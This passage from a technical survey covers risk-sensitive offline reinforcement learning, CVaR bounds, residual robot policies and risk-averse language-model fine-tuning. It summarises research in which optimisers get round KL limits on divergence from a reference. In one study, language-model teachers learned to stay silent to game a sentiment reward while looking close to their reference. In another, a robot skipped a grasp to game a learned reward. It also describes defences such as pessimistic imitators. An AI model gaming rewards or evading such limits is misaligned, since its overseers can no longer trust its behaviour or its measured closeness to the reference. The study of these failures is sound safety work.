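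Wan and colleagues' conclusion that general risk measures are statistically no harder to estimate than the mean holds for the rate but not for the constant, which is 1/α times as large for CVaR. (They define CVaR on the best outcomes, but their theorem also covers the version for the worst outcomes.) In the two-speed example, their sharper bound for a single policy needs about 900,000 recorded trips to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error in the 0.1-CVaR at speed 1.2 is below 65, half the difference between the two speeds' 0.1-CVaRs.

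Tasks with many steps are the subject of Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. An optimized certainty equivalent is a general risk measure of the form

max over b of { b + E[u(Z − b)] },

where u is a concave function that expresses the attitude to risk. Setting u(t) = −max(−t, 0)/α gives CVaR. They treat both static and dynamic CVaR. Their algorithms work backward from the last step and lower the estimated value of each action by a penalty that shrinks with its number of visits. For the static version, they track the amount still to earn, as Bäuerle and Ott do.

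With K recorded episodes of H steps, |S| states and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the best policy's static CVaR is at most about

(H²/α) × √(C|S|/K),

ignoring constants, logarithms and a small rounding error. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the behaviour policy visit any state-action pair. For H = 20, α = 0.1, |S| = 25 and C = 10, this falls to 1 only at about four billion episodes. Wang and colleagues also prove a similar bound for large state spaces, on the assumption that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

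They also give a lower bound, which is meant to show that no algorithm can beat the 1/√K rate. But for the 0.1-CVaR, the risk factor in that bound is zero. The bound describes an agent that earns its reward with probability 1/(2H), so the worst tenth of its episodes have no reward. The bound therefore doesn't show how much data the 0.1-CVaR needs.

Both works compare the learned policy with the best policy, not with the reference. In Wan and colleagues' setting, a comparison with the reference follows easily. If the reference is one of the candidates, the chosen policy's penalised score is at least as high as the reference's, so its CVaR can be lower than the reference's by at most twice the reference's penalty. Wang and colleagues' argument for static CVaR also appears to allow replacing the best policy with the reference, with C equal to 1 because the reference visits exactly what the behaviour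 policy visits.

Neither result covers O-RAAC or UDAC. Wan and colleagues assume known action probabilities and a single decision, and leave sequential problems to future work. Wang and colleagues assume a table of states or known linear features, and both results require a finite set of actions. Both proofs also depend on subtracting a penalty large enough to cover the estimation error, but O-RAAC's actor follows the critic's CVaR estimate with no such penalty.

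## Whether the reference is safe and accurately known

A guarantee that an agent will do no worse than its reference policy offers little safety if the reference is unsafe. The guarantee also applies only to the policy the designer measured the agent against, which is often a learned copy of the original. Arguing that an agent is safe because it stays close to the reference therefore assumes that the original behaviour was safe and that the copy matches it.

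### Average safety, tail safety and recorded conditions

A closeness bound limits the agent's risk only relative to the reference's. Suppose the bound keeps the agent's 0.1-CVaR within 20 points of the reference's. If the reference is a driver who always goes at 1.0, its 0.1-CVaR is 100, so the agent's is at least 80. A driver who always goes at 1.2 has a slightly better mean but a 0.1-CVaR of −30, so with that reference the same bound guarantees only that the agent's is at least −50.

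Typical episodes can look fine even when the worst ones are bad. In the Risky PointMass task, Chen and colleagues also tested Diffusion-QL, a risk-neutral agent that uses a diffusion model as its policy. Its median return was −5.7, close to UDAC's −4.2, but its 0.1-CVaR was −69.2. Its mean was −13.5, so the worst tenth of episodes accounted for about half of its total loss. Chen and colleagues blame the recorded behaviour, which was risk-neutral and which Diffusion-QL learned well. Copying recorded behaviour more accurately does not make an agent safer if that behaviour took the same risks.

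A reference may also be safe only in the conditions where its data were recorded. Suppose all the data come from dry roads, and on wet roads the penalty starts at a speed of 0.8 instead of 1.0. The drivers in the data would slow down in the rain, but a copy trained only on their dry trips may keep driving at 1.0, where its 0.1-CVaR is now −50. A correction with Φ = 0.25 could reduce the speed to a safe 0.75, but the critic has no data from wet roads to learn from.

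The agent's own errors can also change the conditions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned grasp, which can take a robot to states that the demonstrations don't cover.

### Mixed and reckless data

Suppose 80% of recorded trips were driven at speed 1.0 and the other 20%, by reckless drivers, at 1.6. The penalty then occurs on 1% of trips. A copy that reproduces this mix of speeds keeps the same rate, but one that always drives at the average speed, 1.12, which nobody drove, risks the penalty on every trip and incurs it on 5% of them.

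With Φ = 0.25, the averaging copy is easier to repair, because a correction can bring its speed from 1.12 down to 1.0. No safe speed is within reach of 1.6, so a correction trained on CVaR would speed up, as in the earlier speed example, in this case to 1.85. The cap that stops a bad critic from making a careful trip reckless also prevents a good critic from making a reckless trip careful.

Random mistakes in demonstrations are easier to correct than reckless habits. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats each demonstrated action as one of several that the person might have meant, all within a radius Δ, and trains the policy to choose consistently among them. Plain imitation of noisy demonstrations reproduced much of the noise, while a wider radius gave a simpler policy that acted similarly in nearby states. Too wide a radius would presumably erase differences that matter, such as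 slowing down before a bend. If every driver in the data drove too fast, the policy would still drive too fast after their speeds were smoothed.

### When a correction can repair a bad reference

A repair needs a safer action within reach of the proposal and data showing that the action is safer. Limited reach is less of a problem when corrections add up over time. If the action is an acceleration, a correction of −0.25 held for one second lowers the speed by 0.25, even if each step has little effect.

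The data do not have to contain a complete safe episode. UDAC learned to avoid the risky region in PointMass even though no recorded behaviour avoided it, probably because the data included enough separate steps inside and outside the region for the critic to compare them. The critic would have had nothing to compare if the reference had always taken the same route.

The reward also has to reflect the harm. A risk-averse correction improves the worst returns, so it gives the agent no incentive to protect anything important that the return omits. Designers often rely on closeness to the reference to protect those things, which makes it more important that the copy of the reference is accurate.

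### A small divergence in the wrong direction

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximises a flawed reward within a limit on KL(agent ‖ imitation). The limit is meant to keep the agent close to the trusted people whom the imitation copies. But training the imitation makes KL(people ‖ imitation) small, and keeping both divergences small doesn't bound KL(agent ‖ people).

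Suppose the people never take some action, while the imitation and the agent both take it 1% of the time. Then KL(people ‖ imitation) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and KL(agent ‖ imitation) is 0, but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite.

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that one can estimate KL(expert ‖ agent) from recorded actions, but KL(agent ‖ expert) requires the expert's own probabilities. A designer who has only demonstrations therefore can't simply switch from the first to the second.

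When the expert is itself a network, those probabilities are available. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves that a learner can then use the expert as a teacher and find a student policy whose KL(student ‖ teacher) is within a constant factor of the best achievable, plus an error that shrinks like 1/T over T training episodes. The constant depends on the task, and the teacher must cover everything any candidate student might do. One version of the theorem assumes that no course of events is more than e^B times as likely under a student as under the teacher. An agent within b nats of such a student is then within b + B nats of the teacher (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). This repairs the gap, though B can grow with the length of the task and a human teacher can't supply the probabilities.

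### How an optimiser exploits an imitation

The argument of Cohen and colleagues has five premises.

1. The reward is flawed, so a policy that earns nearly the maximum is dangerous.
2. In a new situation, a careful imitator can't rule out everything the demonstrator would never do, so it leaves some probability on such actions.
3. An optimiser can turn this small probability into a certainty. If the imitation would follow some course of action with probability p, following it every time costs ln(1/p) nats. For p = 1/22,026, the cost is 10 nats.
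4. Policies that earn nearly the maximum are simple, in the sense that a short computer program can describe them.
5. An imitator that favours simple explanations gives more probability to simple behaviour.

Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for an idealised imitator, which considers every program that might describe the demonstrator. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and it then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Once something happens that has never happened before, some policy earns as close to the maximum reward as one likes, and its total divergence from the imitation over the rest of its life is small. The limit on this divergence is set by the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the new event and a number that sets the target reward, plus a constant.

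The proof pairs each program that might describe the demonstrator with a second program that acts identically until the new event and then maximises reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, and data from before the event cannot change this ratio because both programs predict the same actions. After the event, the imitation therefore gives the reward-maximising policy at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability, so switching to that policy adds at most Δ ln 2 nats of KL divergence from the imitation. For Δ = 100, this is a one-time total of 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

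More data hardly helps, because although the simplest event that hasn't yet happened takes more bits to describe as the record grows, Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also wait for such an event, imitating without penalty until it happens.

A limit on total variation distance would be worse. Moving a percentage point of probability to an action the reference never takes adds as much to this distance as moving it to one it often takes. The agent therefore moves as much probability as the limit allows to the actions with the highest reward, and no other actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy.

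The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and it shows that a dangerous policy with a small penalty exists, not that training would find it. The conclusion also depends heavily on the theorem's first premise, because an agent that obtained high reward would be nothing to fear if high reward really were good.

### The silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. The base model, Mixtral-8x7B, was the reference and also wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. A conversation ended at 256 tokens (word fragments).

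The usual penalty on divergence was hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it or learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget per conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

Agents allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the base model also predicted more silence. Agents allowed 10 nats did the same less consistently.

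When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. When conversations were lengthened to 512 tokens with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. The divergence per token had halved, so a designer watching only that figure would have thought the agent was closer to its reference.

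This is good evidence that an optimiser can find a simple habit in an imitation and make the agent follow it consistently, with little divergence from the imitation. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the best policies are generally simple. They also didn't measure how often people in the training data fall silent like this. They find it implausible that people do so in even one in 22,000 such conversations, and blaming the imitation depends on that judgement. If people did fall silent that often, a perfect imitation would have allowed the same behaviour within the same 10 nats.

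The work later appeared at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, as *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025).

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

The remedy uses an earlier design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), in which an imitator keeps several models of the demonstrator. It ranks the models by weight, meaning their probability given the data, and trusts each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any trusted model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

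| | Slow down | Hold speed | Swerve | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and give swerving some probability, which an optimiser could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives swerving zero probability, because one plausible model of the demonstrator gives it zero.

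If the trusted models include the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. KL(agent ‖ imitator) is then at least KL(agent ‖ demonstrator), so any agent within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. The true model stays trusted forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight, or at least 99% if α is a hundredth of w.

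The method requires the true demonstrator to be among the models from the start, and the designer has to guess w to choose α. When the trusted models disagree completely, no policy satisfies the limit and the agent can only ask. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator for realistic tasks. Where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend using an ensemble of networks instead, unless there is a strong case that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They also expect the method to hold back an agent that could otherwise far outperform people.

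Requests for help do become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran a toy example in which the imitator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible models of the human agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. With equal starting weights, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example, so the theorem does not explain why so few requests were enough.

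### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that an event which is unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, even in an environment that never restarts. Let p be the event's probability within t steps if the demonstrator always acts, and let s be the limit on the sum of θ³ above. Provided that the environment responds in the same way whoever acts, the probability that the event happens while the true model remains trusted is at most

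t²s / (27 (ln y − ln ln(1 + y))³), where y = (t²s/(27p))^(1/3).

This limit goes to 0 as p does, but extremely slowly. In a favourable case with two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.005 and 100 steps, p has to be less than about 10^−42,800 for the limit to fall below 1%. The theorem is mainly useful for events the demonstrator would never cause, for which the limit is zero.

When requests are rare, a simpler argument gives a more useful limit. While the true model is trusted, the imitator is no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action itself, and it hands the decision to the demonstrator with probability θ. Any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. If the values of θ can never add up to more than 2 over an episode, no event is more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely as under the demonstrator.

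Both limits apply to the imitator acting alone. An agent that maximises reward within a KL budget has more freedom. If the demonstrator would cause an accident once in a billion episodes, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent cause it in about 52% of episodes, and a budget of 0.1 nats in about 0.7%. With the pessimistic imitator as the reference, the budget limits how far the agent can diverge from the real demonstrator, but the budget still has to be small.

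### Asking, abstaining and pessimistic rewards

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense.

For such mentors, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can approach the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. Their agent must measure exactly how similar a new state is to earlier ones, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The upper bound on lost reward also grows almost in proportion to time when states have many dimensions. With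 10 dimensions and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000, ignoring constant factors, or roughly half a point of reward per step.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a computable algorithm related to the pessimistic minimum. The algorithm takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe, but not which ones. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it abstains. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If that average is one in a million and R = 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

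The algorithm abstains more often when the models overlap less. If each round has a 5% chance of acceptance, 100 rounds almost always produce an output, but at 0.1% the algorithm abstains 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Consensus also can't remove a flaw that the models share, and imitations trained on the same data may all give some probability to the same simple habits.

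Another option is to make the reward pessimistic instead of the reference. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved a language model trained on an ordinary learned reward. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, the language model did better without the penalty. This approach challenges the premise that high reward is dangerous, but safety then depends entirely on the reward model. None of these papers tests a reward-maximising agent kept close to a pessimistic imitator, so the main proposal of Cohen and colleagues remains theoretical.

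### Corrections capped in size

O-RAAC limits the size of each correction rather than the KL divergence, so part of the argument doesn't hold for it. Distances between actions obey the triangle inequality, which KL divergences do not. If the copy's proposed action is within e of the demonstrator's and the correction is at most Φ, the agent's action is within e + Φ of the demonstrator's.

A capped correction also can't make rare proposals common. Suppose the copy proposes a wild action once in 22,000 draws. O-RAAC draws one proposal per step, so it has about a 2% chance of receiving a wild one over 500 steps. BCQ draws 10 candidates per step, which raises the chance to about 20%, and it will pick the wild one if its critic overrates it. An agent with a 10-nat budget could choose the same wild action with certainty at one step.

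The two kinds of limit are related when policies are Gaussian. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) shows that, with a fixed spread, a KL limit in every state implies a limit on the distance between the policies' average actions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats on one step allows a shift of about 0.45. A shift of 0.25 uses 3.1 nats, or about 1,560 nats if the agent makes it at each of 500 steps. A size cap of 0.25 therefore allows far more than 10 nats in total, but the agent can't concentrate that divergence in one drastic action.

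The part of the argument that still holds concerns new situations. The error e is small only where the copy has data. Once small corrections have carried the agent into situations where it has none, the cap keeps the agent close only to the copy's guess at what the reference would do.

A designer could adapt the pessimistic idea by training several imitations and allowing only actions within Φ of every action they propose. If at least one imitation matches the demonstrator, any allowed action is also within Φ of the demonstrator's. If the imitations propose speeds of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and Φ = 0.2, the allowed speeds run from 1.1 to 1.2. If Φ = 0.1, no speed is allowed, and the agent would need someone to ask.

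## Bounded changes to robot policies and language models

Engineers already build on frozen reference policies in robotics and language models, and some of the robots have a person standing by to help. These systems differ in whether they limit how far the agent can depart from its reference, and in whether their objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes. O-RAAC does both. Most of the robot systems limit or discourage large deviations but maximise average success, so they test the limit on deviation but not risk aversion.

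### Residual reinforcement learning

In residual reinforcement learning, a robot starts with a policy that imitates human demonstrations. The designer freezes this base policy and trains a small network ξ to correct it, so that the robot carries out

a = b + ξ(s, b),

where b is the base policy's action. This is O-RAAC's formula without the scale Φ, but the robot keeps practising while it learns. Practice removes much of the extrapolation error that troubles offline agents, but the robot may now make its mistakes on real hardware.

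Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained a wheeled humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. Its base policy plans 30 steps at a time for 29 joints, so each plan contains 870 numbers. ξ corrects only the current step, so it outputs 29 numbers and can react to new camera images mid-plan. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

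The robot's success rate at putting a small woolly ball into a box rose from 14% to 64% after 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of movement. Its success rate at passing a package from one hand to the other and into a box rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes. Both policies were tested from the same arrangement of objects, and the evaluators did not know which policy was which until afterwards. The method also succeeded nearly every time on five simulated tasks.

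Ankile and colleagues say that a designer can directly control the size of the corrections, but they give no figure for the cap. The robot also had force sensors in its wrists and software to keep it from hitting itself, so its safety during practice can't be credited to the cap alone.

With this reward, a risk-averse objective would have made little difference. If the robot succeeds with probability p, and we ignore discounting, then

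0.1-CVaR = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/0.1).

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward over the worst 10% of attempts is 0 at a success rate of 14% and still 0 at 64%. Above 90%, it rises with the success rate, so maximising one is the same as maximising the other. Risk aversion matters only if the reward distinguishes a harmless failure, such as a missed grasp, from a harmful one.

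### The base policy as a safety constraint

Ankile and colleagues call the base policy "an implicit safety constraint" because, they say, policies trained without it became faster and more aggressive, which made them unsuitable for a real robot. They give no measurements of force or damage to support this.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a robot arm has to fit a lid into a vent opening one edge at a time, because pushing the lid straight through could damage the parts. The paper compares two methods that let a person step in during training. HIL-SERL, which learns the whole policy, got the lid in on every test trial but pushed it straight through in 16% of them. Res-HIL, which learns corrections to a frozen policy, followed the right order every time. Its insertions took about 6 seconds, close to the base policy's 6.8, while HIL-SERL's successful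 ones took about 2. The methods differ in more than the frozen policy, but the result fits the remark about speed and aggression.

The same experiments also show that a correction can make a policy much worse. Iavorskaia and colleagues re-ran the method of Ankile and colleagues, which uses no human help, on five tasks. The frozen policies succeeded in 60 to 92% of trials on their own, but in only 0 to 4% once the trained corrections were added. Training lasted only 20 to 45 minutes, and longer training or better settings might have helped.

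A fixed cap doesn't prevent this kind of decline if the reward is poor. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) multiplies the correction by a constant that has the same role as Φ. The paper compares two rewards learned from videos of people. One rewards the robot when objects move as they do in the videos, and the other, VIP, when the camera image looks closer to the goal. Each robot practised for 100 attempts, and the table averages three runs.

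| Task | Base policy | Object-motion reward | VIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

With the same correction method, one reward improved the robot and the other made it much worse than its base policy. Even with the cap on corrections, a bad reward could undo a skill. In one cloth-folding run with VIP, the robot learned to skip the grasp and move its hand straight to where the fold should end. Verghese and Atkeson also report that with another training algorithm, learning usually collapsed once the corrections pushed the robot too far from the demonstrations.

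Ankile and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't discover strategies fundamentally different from those in the base policy. The reckless driver in the earlier example had the same problem, since no small correction could reduce a speed of 1.6 to a safe speed. If the people demonstrating the vent task had pushed the lid straight through, small corrections would probably have made the robot push it through more reliably.

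### Corrections where the base policy is unsure

A designer can also limit where the corrections apply. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) add a correction to the base action only when the base policy's uncertainty reaches a threshold τ, so that the robot doesn't waste practice where the base policy already works. They measure uncertainty either by the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded one or by the disagreement among several base policies.

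SPIBB follows the opposite rule, copying the reference where data are scarce and departing from it where they are plentiful. Each rule suits its setting, because an agent with only recorded data can't check a correction in an unfamiliar state, whereas these robots could check theirs in a simulator.

As a safety limit, the threshold is only temporary. It shrinks as

τ = U × exp(−step/d),

where U is its starting value. With d = 200,000, one of the settings used, it falls to 1% of U after about 920,000 steps, and from then on the correction applies almost everywhere. Dodeja and colleagues also tried keeping the threshold fixed, but the robot then struggled to improve on its base policy.

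The method also relies on the base policy being right when it is confident. On two simulated kitchen tasks, the demonstrations included a lot of aimless movement, and the base policy had seen similar states without learning what to do in them. The method failed to improve on the base policy when it used distance to the data, but worked better when it used disagreement among policies. Similarly, a policy copied from a driver who always goes at 1.2 would be confident in that dangerous speed, and the method would not change that speed until the threshold had shrunk.

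### Human intervention and force limits

*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to correct a frozen policy, scales down the learned corrections, and has a person watch the training. The person can replace a correction with their own or end the attempt. The robot stops automatically when a joint reaches its limit or an outside force is too high. In an hour of training to push plugs into sockets, it had 2 emergency stops with a person and 15 without one. The version without a person also learned only corrections to the frozen policy, so starting from that policy did not keep the robot out of danger.

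Better sensing also made a large difference. The robot's hand hid the socket from the cameras, which made it harder for the network to detect what needed correcting. With force measurements as an extra input to the correction, the robot succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 50% without them.

When a person intervenes, Res-HIL trains ξ on the difference between the person's action and the base policy's. It also gives the last three steps before the intervention small penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, compared with a reward of 10 for success. People step in when they expect failure or damage, so these penalties add some information about harm to the reward. When Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the training on human actions, success on an easy insertion task fell from 100% to 20%. Res-HIL mildly penalizes large corrections but sets no hard limit on their size.

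Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Compliant Policy*, connect the correction more directly to physical harm. Their robot arm behaves like a spring that pulls toward a target position. When the arm presses on something that doesn't move, the force is roughly

force = stiffness × distance from the target.

The correction can shift only the target position, while the base policy still sets the stiffness and the angle of the tool. A cap on the shift therefore also caps the extra force, provided that the stiffness is known. A shift of 1 centimetre changes the force by 2 newtons at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, and by 10 newtons at 1,000 newtons per metre.

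Their reward also penalises forces above a limit, and training episodes end in failure if the force reaches a higher emergency limit or the robot uses an unsafe shortcut. They trained the correction in simulation and tested it on a real arm that flips boxes and cubes. Under difficult conditions, such as an unfamiliar object or a shove, the corrected policy succeeded in all 40 trials, compared with 35 for the base policy. If the two were equally reliable, all five failures would come from the base policy only about 3% of the time. Forty successes out of 40 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

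On the cube task, the average peak force fell from 10.0 to 8.5 newtons and varied less between trials. The robot also finished all three tasks 7 to 18% faster, so faster movement doesn't have to mean rougher contact. This is the best evidence here that a small correction can make a real robot gentler. But the training maximised average reward, and the average peak force doesn't show how hard the robot pressed in its worst trials.

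### How a KL penalty limits a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, and nobody can add 0.1 to a word. Designers therefore limit changes in probability instead. The reference is usually a model that has already learned from examples of good answers. Further training then scores each answer y to a prompt x by

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

where r is the reward, π is the new model and π_ref is the reference. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is KL(π ‖ π_ref), so β is the price of each nat of divergence.

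This penalty discourages large changes to the reference model but does not forbid them. The model with the best average score multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, no answer becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. An answer with zero probability under the reference remains impossible, but a reference that is an imperfect imitation rules out very little.

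### Training on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) combines the KL penalty with a risk-averse objective. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts and a separate model scores the answers. Training uses the whole batch at first, then gradually drops the highest-scoring answers until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains. This way, the model trains on some good answers before training concentrates on failures.

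The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one task, the model continues a film review and gets a higher reward for positive sentiment. In the other two, it continues online text, some of it abusive, and gets a higher reward for avoiding toxic language. The table gives the average score on the worst prompts, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference | Ordinary fine-tuning | Risk-averse fine-tuning |
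|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training did best on all three tasks. On the two toxicity tasks, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were several times the variation between training runs. On film reviews, the variation was much larger (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51). A single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J also improved the film-review score, from −1.51 to −1.11.

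The "worst prompts" are those whose own text scored lowest, so these figures are averages over difficult prompts. They don't measure how bad the model's worst answers to a given prompt are. A model could answer abusive prompts well on average and still produce a terrible answer once in a thousand tries.

The film-review task is also a questionable test of safety. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which earns a high score but contradicts the review. Chaudhary and colleagues checked language quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to a fixed sample of good text. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4, but it can't detect such contradictions because the sample contains only positive reviews.

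Some of the gain may also come from a looser bound. During training, Chaudhary and colleagues adjust β to keep the average KL divergence near a target. The risk-averse version computes that average from only the worst answers, so the same target may allow a different total divergence. Comparing the two methods at equal divergence from the reference would show whether a looser bound contributes to the gain.

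### An adjustable level of caution

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is. Their objective is the CVaR of G over the answers to each prompt, which does cover the model's worst answers. They write CVaR with a threshold, as in the earlier formula, and train a small network to predict the best threshold for each prompt and α.

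The risk-averse objective also strengthens the bound, because G includes the KL term. If all answers to a prompt have the same reward, the worst tenth by G are those whose probability has risen most above the reference's, and CVaR gives them ten times their usual weight.

Their main experiments use Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, with five random seeds. For comparison, they trained separate models with the method of Chaudhary and colleagues at fixed values of α. Each cell in the table gives the 0.2-CVaR and then the 0.8-CVaR of the scores, and higher is better. The safety task rewards harmless answers.

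| Task | Fixed α = 0.1 | Fixed α = 0.9 | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8.48 / 9.14 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 8.54 / 9.19 |
| Film reviews | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.90 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | −0.105 / −0.086 | −0.292 / −0.094 | −0.105 / −0.083 |

The two fixed models are a good test of risk aversion because they share a training method and differ in α. The cautious model has a much better tail on all three tasks. It also has the better 0.8-CVaR on the safety and toxicity tasks, so caution did not hurt performance there even on a measure close to the average. There is a trade-off only on the film reviews, where the standard deviations are about 0.25. The adjustable model matches or slightly beats the better fixed model in every cell, although its training did not include α = 0.2 or 0.8.

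Liu and colleagues also had a larger language model rate the answers for safety, in case training had exploited the original scoring models. The adjustable model did about as well as models trained separately for each α, and far better than the untrained model. But they report the share of comparisons each model won, which counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally as one loss. They acknowledge that human ratings are still missing.

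### Steering a diffusion model

Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer a diffusion model while it generates, without retraining it. Each output has a cost c, and they minimise

(1 − w) × mean cost + w × CVaR of the cost + β × KL(steered path ‖ original path).

The path is the whole sequence of denoising steps, and w sets the balance between the mean and the tail. CVaR here is the average of the highest fraction α of costs, so a lower value is better.

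They again write CVaR with a threshold, k. If w = 1, the best steered model multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to

exp(−max(c − k, 0)/(αβ)).

Outputs with a cost of at most k keep their relative odds, and outputs with a higher cost become rarer. With α = 0.1 and β = 10, an output whose cost is 3 above k has its weight multiplied by e⁻³, or about 0.05.

This formula tightly limits how far the steered model can move from the original. If 80% of the original outputs have a cost of at most k, then no output becomes more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely as before. As with a quantilizer, the limit also covers harms that the cost doesn't measure. The limit is looser when w is below 1, because the mean term also shifts probability among the lower-cost outputs.

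To apply the formula, the sampler draws several candidates from the frozen model at each denoising step and favours those with low predicted final costs. Liang and Yu find k by a numerical search. The function they search can have several local minima, so they add a quadratic term that leaves only one but shifts the answer slightly.

They prove how many samples are enough to bring the output distribution within a chosen total variation distance of the ideal steered distribution, assuming that costs have known limits and the resampling is exact. The guarantee covers only sampling accuracy, so it doesn't show that the ideal distribution is safe or close to the original model. Even accurate sampling leaves some uncertainty about the tail. By the proposition of Fukazawa and colleagues, a distance of 0.01 allows the 0.1-CVaR to differ by up to a tenth of the range of costs.

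In experiments with artificial data and with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the method did better than risk-neutral steering in the tail of worst outcomes, and its average performance stayed competitive. The image rewards measured how well a picture compresses and how attractive it is according to a scoring model, neither of which is a measure of harm.

### What the bounds measure and what harm was recorded

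| Work | What limits the deviation | Objective | Evidence about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankile and colleagues | Size of each correction | Average success | A remark about aggressive behaviour |
| Dodeja and colleagues | Where corrections apply, at first | Average reward | None |
| Verghese and Atkeson | Fixed scale on corrections | Average learned reward | Task failures |
| Liu and colleagues (HiL-ResRL) | Scale on corrections, human control | Average success | Emergency stops |
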